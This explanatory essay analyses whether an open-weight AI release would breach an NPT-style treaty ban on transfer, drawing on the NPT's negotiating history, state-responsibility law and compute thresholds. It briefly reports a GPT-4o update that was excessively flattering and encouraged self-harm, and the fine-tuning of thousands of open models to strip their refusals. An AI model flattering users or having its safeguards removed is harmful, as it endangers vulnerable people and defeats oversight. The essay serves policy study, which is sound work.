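# Would Publishing AI Model Weights Breach a Treaty Ban on Transfer "to Any Recipient Whatsoever"?

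## Open-weight release and the NPT's ban on transfer

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its first article forbids the nuclear powers that the treaty recognises from transferring such weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". Since 2023, researchers have drafted treaties that would restrict advanced artificial intelligence, some modelled on the NPT. An AI model is easier to hand over than a warhead, because its developer can give it to the whole world by putting a file on a public website. Whether that act would by itself break a transfer ban copied from the NPT depends on the ban's wording and on what the developer hands over by publishing the file.

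### Weights, and what a release consists of

An AI model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. In training, a computer runs the model on a vast number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described weights in a 2024 report as numerical values that a model has learned during training, and added that architecture and training data also affect performance. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion of these numbers, called parameters, according to *What went into training DeepSeek R1* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

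Training, which sets a model's weights, is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the chip time for DeepSeek-V3's main training run cost about $5.3 million, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

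An open-weight release means posting that file for anyone to download. People often call the result "open source", loosely, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and the data to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven degrees of access, from a model that no outsider can touch to one whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction. In the first four the developer keeps the file. A customer of Anthropic's Claude 4 sends requests to a machine that Anthropic controls and gets answers back; OpenAI let customers adapt GPT-5 to their own needs, and still kept the weights. In the last three degrees the user has a copy. A ban on transferring models bites most plainly at the step from the fourth degree to the fifth, because there an outsider first receives the model itself. (A ban that also covers *control* over the model leaves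 some room to argue about hosted access.)

Developers can also limit or stage a release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes access for vetted researchers only, and staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and monitors the effects at each step. The developer can name the recipients of a researcher-only release, much as an arms shipment has a consignee, whereas anyone can download publicly posted weights.

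The developer usually uploads the weights to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, with documentation and a licence that may forbid certain uses. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that DeepSeek-V3's licence, for example, rules out military applications and harming minors. NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce. People then download the file and run it on their own hardware or on rented servers. Many of them change the model. They may store its numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, merge it with other models, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. Some post their altered versions for others to download, on pages that the original developer never sees. A release doesn't need a central host. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a protocol in which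 users pass pieces of a file to one another.

### Why the developer cannot recall a copy

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, and outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It gave up the ability to undo a release this way when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and there is no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing existing copies.

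*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do besides going back to an earlier version: monitor usage, limit how fast anyone uses the model, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. The host loses all these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. The safeguards inside the model are not much more durable. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable such refusals, and they conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Defences against tampering can make this take more work.

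Even if an open-weight release can never be fully reversed, the model can become harder to obtain. Platforms can delete it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual bad actors, though motivated ones can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. NTIA adds that the largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, so legal takedown requests affect them more than they affect models that fit on a laptop.

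This changes the possible remedies for a treaty breach. A state that wrongly shipped a weapon abroad could in principle demand it back or destroy it, but a state whose laboratory wrongly posted a model could do little more than take down the page and forbid further copying at home. A second difficulty is evidence. Casper and colleagues stress how hard it is to trace where open models go and who uses them, so a rule that depended on showing that a particular government or group had received the model would often fail for lack of proof.

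### The NPT's bargain

The treaty divides its parties into two classes. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons. In Article II, the other parties undertake not to receive, make or seek them, and in Article III they accept safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In exchange, Article IV protects every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all of them to the fullest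 possible exchange of equipment and information for it. In Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

Article I's transfer clause bans handing over nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". Its assistance clause bans helping, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The transfer clause seems the better fit for an upload, which has no particular addressee, because it applies whoever the recipient is.

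The NPT comparison fits less well for the item being transferred. The treaty bans the transfer of weapons while encouraging the transfer of peaceful technology, which is possible because a warhead and a power reactor are different objects. It does not define "nuclear weapon" at all. With a general-purpose AI model, the same file that helps a doctor draft notes may also help someone plan a cyberattack. An AI treaty therefore has to define its controlled item, the thing that parties may not transfer, and the drafts do so mostly by size.

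Two draft AI treaties draw on the NPT. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) names the NPT among its sources and would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a set size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's opening article, which bans developing or deploying superintelligence, is modelled on Article I of the NPT.

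Neither draft is law, and no AI treaty with an NPT-style transfer clause is in force. Miotti offered his text as a template for governments. MIRI does not expect states to adopt its draft right away, and it sketches a slower path that would begin with a joint American and Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The general idea of applying arms control to AI is also still under study. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that would evaluate how well existing non-proliferation frameworks work for AI. So nobody who publishes weights today breaches such a clause, and the question is how its words would apply if states adopted them.

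### What counts as a breach per se

Suppose a treaty bans its parties from transferring AI models of a defined kind to any recipient whatsoever, and a developer posts the weights of such a model for anyone to download. Is posting the weights a breach by itself?

A breach per se is complete once the act is done. The complaining state need not prove intent to harm, actual harm, or who the recipient was. Speeding works this way in most countries. A driver who exceeds the limit commits the offence even on an empty road and with good motives. For dangerous driving, a court also has to look at the circumstances. If posting weights is like speeding, the developer's good intentions and download logs have no bearing on whether a breach occurred, though they might affect how other states respond. If it is more like dangerous driving, the complaining state has to show something further, such as a recipient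 whom the treaty meant to exclude. That helps the publisher, because it is hard to trace who receives open models.

Treaties bind states, but companies publish most open models. In Article I of the NPT, a state makes a promise about its own conduct, so anyone alleging a breach of a similarly worded clause would have to explain why a company's release counts as a transfer by the state. Miotti's draft covers private uploads much more directly, because each state undertakes to prohibit transfers by civilians as well as the military.

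The debate over whether open release is wise has little to do with treaty language. Open weights let researchers examine a model independently, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. In 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the US government against restricting the wide availability of weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concedes that open models have no "kill switch" but still calls a ban a big mistake, because Chinese developers would go on supplying the world. The *MAIAM* paper takes the opposite view for the most capable tier of systems but would keep weaker ones open.

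Much of this debate is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable model is already public, releasing another adds little risk, which is a reasonable argument for allowing it. But that doesn't show that the release complies with the treaty. A ban on transferring models above a certain size would apply no matter how many similar models were already public, and would miss a dangerous model just under the limit. A release could therefore be harmless, or even beneficial, and still break the treaty.

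### Four test models

Both drafts measure size by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Miotti's draft requires states to regulate the development and use of systems above 10^21 FLOP, his Danger Threshold, and to prohibit them above 10^24, his Moratorium Threshold. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans any training above 10^24. It also bans post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23.

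Four hypothetical open releases, test models A to D, fall on different sides of these lines.

| Test model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under Miotti's draft | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10^20 | Below both thresholds | Below every threshold |
| B | 5×10^21 | Regulated | Below every threshold |
| C | 5×10^23 | Regulated | Training monitored |
| D | 3×10^24 | Prohibited | Training prohibited |

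The entries give each model's size band. A rule against training a model of a given size does not automatically forbid publishing one, especially one that already exists, so the last column does not yet show whether a developer may publish the weights.

Model D has a real counterpart in DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates the compute for V3's main training run by multiplying roughly six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of text) by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. This gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 3×10^24. The estimate would have to be more than three times too high for the model to fall below the 10^24 threshold. DeepSeek later turned V3 into R1, a model that works through problems at length before it answers. Epoch AI puts the core of that extra training at 6.1×10^23 FLOP, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two.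 Even half that amount is well over MIRI's limit on post-training, so R1 would have exceeded that limit even if V3 had stayed below the 10^24 threshold.

None of the four is large by present standards. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* counts 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold more than three times D's size. C is not unusual either, since Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* already listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by 2024, up from 11 in 2020. The thresholds in both drafts fall among sizes that developers reached years ago, and DeepSeek-V3's weights have been public since December 2024.

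## What NPT Article I forbids, and how its words apply to an upload

Article I of the NPT has a transfer clause and an assistance clause. In the text UNODA publishes, the transfer clause commits each nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever" nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices, or "control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly". The assistance clause commits the same states "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or "otherwise acquire" such weapons or devices, or control over them.

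Lawyers interpret Article I using the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under the convention's Article 31, they start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and take account of any later agreement or consistent practice among the parties. If the meaning is still unclear, Article 32 allows them to consult the record of the negotiations. The convention took effect only in 1980, ten years after the NPT, but Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, a legal study of how nuclear powers share weapons with allies, notes that lawyers widely regard both articles as customary law that already applied in 1970.

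The same rules would govern an AI treaty that borrowed the sentence. The NPT's negotiating record would not be the AI treaty's record, so a court couldn't simply apply the NPT's answers to the new treaty. Still, drafters who copy a phrase with this much history probably mean something close to what it meant before, and the 1960s record is the best evidence of that earlier meaning.

### The controlled item

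According to Shaker's three-volume history, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), the amended US draft of the NPT from March 1966 left a blank for a definition after the words "nuclear weapons", and the negotiators never filled it. Shaker was a member of the Egyptian delegation in Geneva, and some of the arguments he records are ones his own side lost.

The NPT's drafters could have used either of two existing definitions of a nuclear weapon. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines an atomic weapon as a device using atomic energy whose principal purpose is use as a weapon or the development of one. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, instead covers any device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and whose characteristics suit it to warlike use. Applied to AI, a purpose test would permit nearly every open release, because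 few developers train a language model principally as a weapon. A characteristics test would disregard the developer's purpose and could ban the release of a general-purpose model because of what the model can do.

The NPT doesn't define "nuclear weapon", and American officials read the term narrowly. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress in 1966 that a nuclear-powered submarine is not a nuclear weapon. In April 1967 the United States sent the Soviet Union a set of answers to questions from NATO allies, usually called the Questions and Answers, which explained that the ban covered "bombs and warheads". Secretary of State Dean Rusk repeated this to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1968, saying that the treaty doesn't prohibit handing over missiles or other delivery systems as long as no bomb or warhead goes with them. *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*,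 a law-journal article, records that the Senate consented to ratification by 83 votes to 15 in March 1969.

The weight of this record is disputed. Under the Vienna rules, negotiating papers count only if they show a common understanding among all the negotiators. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that the Soviets and key members of the negotiating committee had seen the Questions and Answers and had not objected. Hood finds this insufficient. The United States published the document only eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed, and a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing the American position. An American briefing paper from March 1967, *Questions Most Likely to be Asked*, considers whether the Soviets might read the treaty differently, and its answer begins "We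 can never be sure". But the disagreements Hood traces are about stationing weapons abroad, training allied crews and joint planning, not whether "nuclear weapons" meant bombs and warheads, so that part of the American reading is more secure than the rest.

Article I also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", which is the closest the treaty comes to a rule about dual-use technology. In the 1960s, governments hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and build dams, and Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to make explosives for such purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union refused because no one could tell a peaceful explosive from a bomb, and most other states agreed with them. As compensation, Article V promised the benefits of peaceful explosions to the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States had proposed that the state supplying the explosive keep control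 of it throughout. Hosted access to an AI model is much like this, since the customer uses the model while the owner keeps the weights.

This precedent weakens a common defence of open models, that most people use them harmlessly. Where the peaceful object and the dangerous object were the same, the drafters banned its transfer. *Pages 125-126 from rg 0383 ud-wx-1343-q container 2* (2023), a summary of an archived American document on the treaty, describes the ban as covering explosive devices that can serve as weapons or can easily be adapted into them. Ease of adaptation would be a severe test for AI models, because fine-tuning costs so little.

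### Transfer, recipient and control

Hood cites two Merriam-Webster definitions of "transfer", which are to convey something from one person, place or situation to another, and to make over possession or control. They lead to different results for the American bombs stationed in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, which have moved to another country but remain under US control in peacetime. Hood concludes that neither the text, nor the record, nor fifty years of review conferences settles whether stationing is lawful. Fisher relied on the second definition when he conceded to Congress that the treaty wouldn't stop the Soviets from placing missiles in Cuba if they kept control of them, though he assumed that the United States would react as it had in 1962.

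An open release falls outside that dispute because both senses of "transfer" apply. A copy goes from the developer to a stranger, who can then run it, alter it and pass it on without asking anyone. Even under the most permissive position in the talks, put forward by the British delegate, proliferation happens when a state or group of states gains its own independent ability to fire nuclear weapons. Someone who holds a model's weights has the same kind of independence. The AI case that resembles stationing is a developer keeping its weights on rented machines in a foreign data centre, because the file has crossed a border but nobody else controls it.

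Shaker also reports that Egypt, then officially the United Arab Republic, proposed in 1967 to ban transfer "in any form whatsoever". Its delegate explained that a transfer might be a gift or a sale, permanent or temporary, and might convey full ownership or only some of its attributes. The Americans and Soviets, who had drafted the treaty together, rejected the amendment on the ground that Article I already had no loopholes. If they were right, it makes no difference that a download is free or that the licence reserves some rights to the developer.

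The first American draft, in 1965, banned only transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. Malta pointed out that this left out individuals and other private recipients. The final words, "any recipient whatsoever", close that gap. Shaker reads them as covering states, groups of states, companies and individual people, whether or not their governments have joined the treaty. They cover even another nuclear power. The United States supplied Britain with Polaris missiles, but Britain had to fit its own warheads. The wording would also rule out a nuclear-armed United Nations force, an idea that had divided Washington and Moscow in 1962. A student who downloads a model at home is plainly a recipient in this sense.

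The treaty doesn't define control either, but in March 1966 the United States proposed defining it as the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision of an existing nuclear-weapon state. This definition works well as a test for AI. A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it, but loses control of every copy that someone downloads. A licence that forbids military use withholds the right to use the model that way but not the ability, and the American delegate insisted that control was a matter of ability as well as right.

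The Americans also told the committee that codes and electronic devices prevented unauthorised use of their weapons in Europe. The Soviet delegate asked what would happen if an ally found a way to open the lock. People routinely fine-tune open models to remove their refusals, which are a comparable safeguard.

The words "directly, or indirectly" cover transfers through intermediaries. The 1965 American draft mentioned indirect transfer only "through a military alliance", and the final text dropped that limit. Switzerland told the negotiators in 1967 that it understood "indirect" to mean supply through a third state. Gerard Smith, Fisher's superior at the arms control agency, told senators in 1969 that the words, which also appear in many American statutes, were meant to prevent evasion through an intermediary outside the treaty. Shaker would include individuals, companies and international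 organisations among the intermediaries. So a state would not avoid the ban by posting weights through a hosting platform or a foreign subsidiary.

### Arguments that an upload is a transfer

A state complaining of an upload would start with the breadth of "any recipient whatsoever". If a party may not give a model to one unauthorised person, it can hardly be allowed to give it to everyone. The state would add that a downloader receives a working copy of the model, not just a description of it, and that Article I does not mention intent, knowledge or harm.

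The general law of state responsibility supports that last point. The International Law Commission (ILC), the United Nations body that drafts codifications of international law, set out the accepted rules in articles in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaks one of its obligations. Intent matters only if the obligation itself requires it. An upload could therefore breach Article I even if the publisher wanted only to help researchers.

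One reply open to the publisher's government is that a transfer requires an act by the transferor, even if its motives don't count. On this reading, thieves who copy weights from a badly secured server have not received them from the state. Egypt warned the committee in 1966 that the drafts overlooked transfers through omission, negligence, carelessness or accident, and Article I mentions none of these. This is a fair defence to a leak, but it does not help a developer who posts a model on purpose.

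The other reply is that a copy works only for someone with enough computing power, so most people who download a very large model can't use it. On the American reading of the NPT, a warhead counts even without a missile to carry it, which suggests that weights should count even without the chips to run them. The publisher would say that chips are more like plutonium than missiles, because without them the file is as inert as a drawing of a bomb. I don't think the plutonium comparison holds, because states guard plutonium, while anyone with a credit card can rent a server by the hour.

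### Arguments that it is not

The publisher's government could argue that posting weights online is not a "transfer" in the ordinary sense of the word. People say that a newspaper publishes an article, not that it transfers the article to its readers. The government could add that a transfer needs a recipient, which a file on a website does not have. Article II supports the need for a recipient, because non-nuclear states promise in it not to "receive the transfer".

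Article I requires a recipient, though nobody has to identify them, so strictly the breach is complete when someone else first receives a copy. If the developer uses a hosting platform, that happens during the upload, because the company running the platform receives a copy. If the developer posts the file on its own server or releases it through BitTorrent, it happens when the first outsider obtains a complete file. The complaining state would have to prove that an outsider got the model, but not who it was, and a public download counter would be enough. Posting the file is therefore not quite a breach by itself, though if people want the model, someone will soon receive a copy.

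The treaty's object and purpose suggest that an upload can be a transfer even though the developer keeps the original. The contrary argument is that to "make over" something suggests parting with it. A warhead can be in only one place at a time, whereas copying a file leaves the developer with the original and creates a second model on someone else's machine. On this view, an upload is closer to helping someone manufacture a model than to handing one over. But the treaty's purpose is to limit how many actors have the weapon, and a donor who could give away a warhead and still have it would frustrate that purpose more than one who gave it up. The proposed American definition of control supports the same reading, since it depended only on what the recipient could do, not on whether the giver had lost anything.

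The hardest argument to answer is that weights are information, while the transfer ban in Article I covers devices. "Nuclear weapons" meant bombs and warheads. The Soviet draft of September 1965 would also have banned passing on information or documentation about the use of nuclear weapons, and Shaker notes that this ban did not reappear in the treaty. Article IV, which encourages the exchange of information for peaceful uses, also supports this reading. A nuclear power that gave away the blueprint of a bomb would have to answer under the assistance clause, and on this argument the same applies to a party that gives away a model.

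The complainant can reply that a blueprint describes a bomb, whereas the weights are most of the model itself. Someone who receives a bomb design still needs fissile material, workshops and skilled people, while someone who receives weights only needs to load them. The fact that the Soviet ban was dropped is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Shaker, the ban would have kept NATO's non-nuclear members from learning about the alliance's nuclear strategy, so dropping it was part of the dispute over alliance planning and had little to do with designs.

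I find the complainant's side more convincing given the treaty's purpose, but the ordinary meaning of "device" or "weapon" can't settle whether a file is a thing or only information. An AI treaty has to settle that by definition. If it names model weights as the controlled item, a publisher can't escape the ban by arguing that they are only information. But if it names only "AI systems", a publisher can still argue that a system is a model running on hardware and that a file on a website isn't one.

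### The assistance clause and the duty not to receive

If the information argument succeeds, the complaint relies on the assistance clause, which covers help given "in any way" but only to non-nuclear-weapon states. Shaker confirms that nuclear powers may help one another, and that the drafters meant to leave room for American help with the design and manufacture of British weapons. India objected, without success, that less advanced nuclear powers could catch up this way.

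A public upload fits the assistance clause badly. A complainant would have to name a non-nuclear state that the upload helped to make or acquire a weapon, and would often fail because open models are so hard to trace. A private citizen's download is not an acquisition by the citizen's government. "Encourage" and "induce" also suggest dealings with a particular state. The clause could, however, cover things that the transfer clause misses, such as training code or a detailed technical report. If an AI treaty copied both halves of Article I, a laboratory in one recognised AI power could lawfully send its training recipe, but not its finished weights, to a laboratory in another.

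Article II puts the matching duty on the non-nuclear states, which may not receive nuclear weapons, or control over them, "from any transferor whatsoever". Under an AI treaty on this pattern, no government would be in breach merely because a model was on a public website, since receiving takes an act. But a government would be in breach if one of its ministries downloaded the model to summarise its correspondence. One release might lead dozens of governments to break the treaty without much thought.

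A publisher could argue for a narrower reading of "transfer". Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows an interpreter to look beyond the text when its ordinary meaning leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result, and dozens of accidental violations look unreasonable. But those violations result from putting general-purpose models on the list of controlled items. Reading "transfer" more narrowly would not remove the problem, because Article II also bans acquiring the item in any other way.

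Copying also exposes a gap in Article I, which binds only the nuclear-weapon states because the drafters assumed that nobody else would have a weapon to transfer. If a government agency in a non-nuclear state downloaded a model and posted it again, it would break Article II by receiving the model, but the transfer clause would not cover its upload. Egypt pointed out a related gap in 1967, which is that Article II doesn't expressly forbid a non-nuclear state to help another one build a bomb. The Americans and Soviets replied that such help would be a violation anyway, or would at least raise the presumption that the helper wanted weapons for itself. Shaker still considers the gap a serious loophole.

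### Whether a company's release counts as the state's act

The gap between a state's promise and a company's conduct also came up in the NPT talks. Egypt proposed requiring each nuclear-weapon state to take appropriate measures to keep any person, company or other body under its jurisdiction from taking part in anything the article prohibits. Its delegate argued that independent firms play a large part in armaments, and that such an important treaty shouldn't depend on differences between national legal systems. Nigeria proposed a similar text that would have applied to every party.

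The co-authors refused Egypt's request about private suppliers, for different reasons. The Soviet delegate said that Articles I and II already covered private individuals and associations as possible recipients, which did not address suppliers. The American delegate said that his country's laws kept nuclear weapons work under government control, so the undertakings of governments were the ones that mattered. This did address suppliers, but it relied on a government monopoly that does not exist in AI, where companies own the weights and decide whether to publish them.

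Egypt didn't insist. Shaker adds that a violation by private persons would engage the responsibility of the state with jurisdiction over them, under well-established legal norms. The ILC's later articles are narrower. They make a state responsible for its own organs, for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state is also responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. It is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company is on its territory or because the state owns its shares. But it can be responsible for failing to stop the company if some obligation required it to try.

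Article I does not expressly impose such an obligation, although the drafters had models for one. In the Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which Shaker quotes, each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear test explosions. In the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the Latin American states undertook to "prohibit and prevent" nuclear weapons on their territories, and Hood reports that they wanted the same formula in Article I. The NPT has only "not to transfer". An interpreter comparing these texts would probably conclude that the missing verbs matter. Drafters of AI treaties have tended to include them. In MIRI's treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, for example, each party must "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction.

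Even then, a duty to prevent may not require a state to succeed. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, and that a state doesn't break this duty just because genocide occurs. If a court read an AI treaty the same way, a government that had passed a ban, inspected its laboratories and still missed one upload would have a defence, because the upload alone would not put the state in breach. Drafters who want any upload to count as a breach by the state would need to write that each party shall ensure that no transfer takes place.

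### A file left online

A warhead is handed over once, but a posted file is sent out again with every download. The ILC's articles distinguish a completed act whose effects continue from a breach that itself continues. Killing a foreign official is a completed act, however long the consequences last, while unlawfully detaining one is a breach that continues until release.

Leaving a file online has features of both a one-time act and a continuing one. The upload happens on one day, but as long as a state laboratory's server keeps sending out copies, the laboratory is still transferring the model, either in one continuing breach or in a series of separate ones. The transfer stops when the laboratory takes the page down. The copies already in circulation are then effects of a past breach, and the state's remaining duty is to repair the harm. The ILC's articles put restitution first unless it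 is materially impossible, as it nearly always will be with downloaded weights.

Whether posting is a completed or a continuing act matters most for files that developers posted before an AI treaty entered into force, because a state cannot breach a treaty before the treaty binds it. If posting is a completed act, the transfer clause would never cover models that were already online. If it is a continuing act, a state whose laboratory leaves its old files up would be in breach from the first day. If the treaty also required states to prevent transfers, the same would hold for companies' files, and the state where a hosting platform operates would have to get them removed, including altered versions that users have posted. Careful drafters would specify which meaning they intend, perhaps by setting a date before which releases don't count.

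### The NPT sentence with "frontier AI model" in it

Here is Article I with the nouns changed. It is an illustration, and no government or drafter has proposed it:

> Each frontier-AI State Party to the Treaty undertakes not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever frontier AI models or control over such models directly, or indirectly; and not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce any non-frontier-AI State to develop or otherwise acquire frontier AI models, or control over such models.

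Let "frontier AI model" mean the weights of any model whose training took more than 10^24 FLOP. Under this definition, test model D, trained with 3×10^24 FLOP, is a controlled item, and test model C isn't.

Suppose a private company in a frontier-AI state posts D, a controlled item, on a hosting platform under a permissive licence. The company transfers D as soon as the platform holds a copy, and each person who downloads it also gets control of it. The upload meets every element of the transfer clause except the first, because the state has not transferred anything. Unless the government instructed the company to publish, directed the release, or later adopted it as its own, the state is not in breach, even though anyone can now download the model. A minister's praise for the release would not change this, because approving of a release is not enough to adopt it.

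A government that had licensed the release would be easier to accuse of a breach, because the licence is the state's own act. Other parties could argue that by granting it the state transferred D indirectly, or at least encouraged other states to acquire it.

If a national laboratory posts the same file, its conduct counts as the state's own, because the laboratory is an organ of the state. The breach is complete when the first copy reaches an outsider. It is no defence that the laboratory meant to help hospitals or that a dozen similar models were already public. The state is responsible even if the researcher posted the file against orders, because under the ILC's articles a state is responsible for officials who exceed their authority, as long as they act in their official capacity.

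| Who posts test model D | If the state must only refrain | If the state must also prohibit and prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A company, with no government role | No breach | Breach if the state did not take reasonable steps to stop it |
| A company, on the government's instructions | Breach | Breach |
| A government laboratory | Breach | Breach |

The table assumes that weights are the controlled item. If the definition covered only complete systems running on hardware, posting the file would not breach the transfer clause in any of the three rows. Other parties would have to rely on the assistance clause and name a non-frontier state that the upload had helped.

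## Published nuclear weapon designs

The dispute over whether weights are a thing or only information has a loose precedent, because sensitive material about nuclear weapons has reached the public before. The US government released an official history of the atomic bomb in 1945. In the 1960s, a weapons laboratory paid young physicists to find out how much of a bomb design an outsider could work out from public sources. A magazine printed an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979 after a court fight, and in 2006 the US government posted Iraqi papers on nuclear weapons on a website.

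The NPT took effect in March 1970, so Article I could apply only to the events of 1979 and 2006. A search found no state that called either of them a breach, but some may have complained in private, as governments often do on such matters.

### The Smyth Report

Major General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In April 1944 he commissioned a history of it for public release from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, mainly so that people who had worked in secret would get some recognition. Groves, Smyth and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, agreed that the history could include information if readers needed it to understand the project, if scientists already knew it or could deduce it, or if it had no significance for making bombs.

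The US government gave the Smyth Report to the press on 11 August 1945 and to the public the next day, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Princeton University Press published it as a book, and Soviet publishers printed a Russian translation in 1946. No statute on atomic information existed yet, so the army and the president decided whether to release it. The NPT was still more than twenty years away.

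Groves's test partly resembles the marginal-risk argument for open models, since it allowed the release of anything others could deduce. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such exception.

Official attitudes soon hardened. In October 1945 President Truman told Congress that the essential theory behind the bomb was already widely known. In February 1946 the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet embassy clerk in Canada, had defected, and that Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. Congress was then debating an atomic energy bill, and members changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Truman signed the bill as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

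### The Nth Country Experiment

*The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* opens by quoting President Kennedy, who had spoken of a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. Strategists in the 1960s called the next state to get the bomb the "Nth country". In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out how hard it would be for such a country to design a bomb.

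Livermore hired three physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support from the laboratory. Livermore asked them to design an explosive with a militarily significant yield, and to imagine a small nation that would gain real influence abroad by building a few.

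The experiment ended on 10 April 1967, after three person-years of work. Livermore's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible, but nobody built or tested the device. The government has released only a heavily redacted summary, so it is hard to know exactly what the experts concluded.

The laboratory kept the design secret under the Atomic Energy Act, even though the physicists had worked from public sources. Article I of the NPT did not apply because the treaty was not in force and the design went to no outside recipient.

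If three newly qualified physicists could produce a credible design from library sources, as in the Livermore experiment, then publishing a design saves a determined government some time but does not remove its main obstacle, which is getting plutonium or enriched uranium. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, applies its inspections to nuclear material, not knowledge. No public evidence links that choice to the Livermore result, but the result helps explain why the choice was sensible.

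### Restricted data and prior restraint

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which the 1954 act kept. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin set out the definition, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

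Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The government interprets this to cover even data that a private citizen puts together from public sources. Export controls, by contrast, have a public-domain exclusion for published information.

The 1954 act prohibits anyone from communicating, transmitting or disclosing restricted data to any person "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The government must therefore show that the publisher had reason to believe this, as well as that it disclosed the data. The transfer clause in Article I has no such condition.

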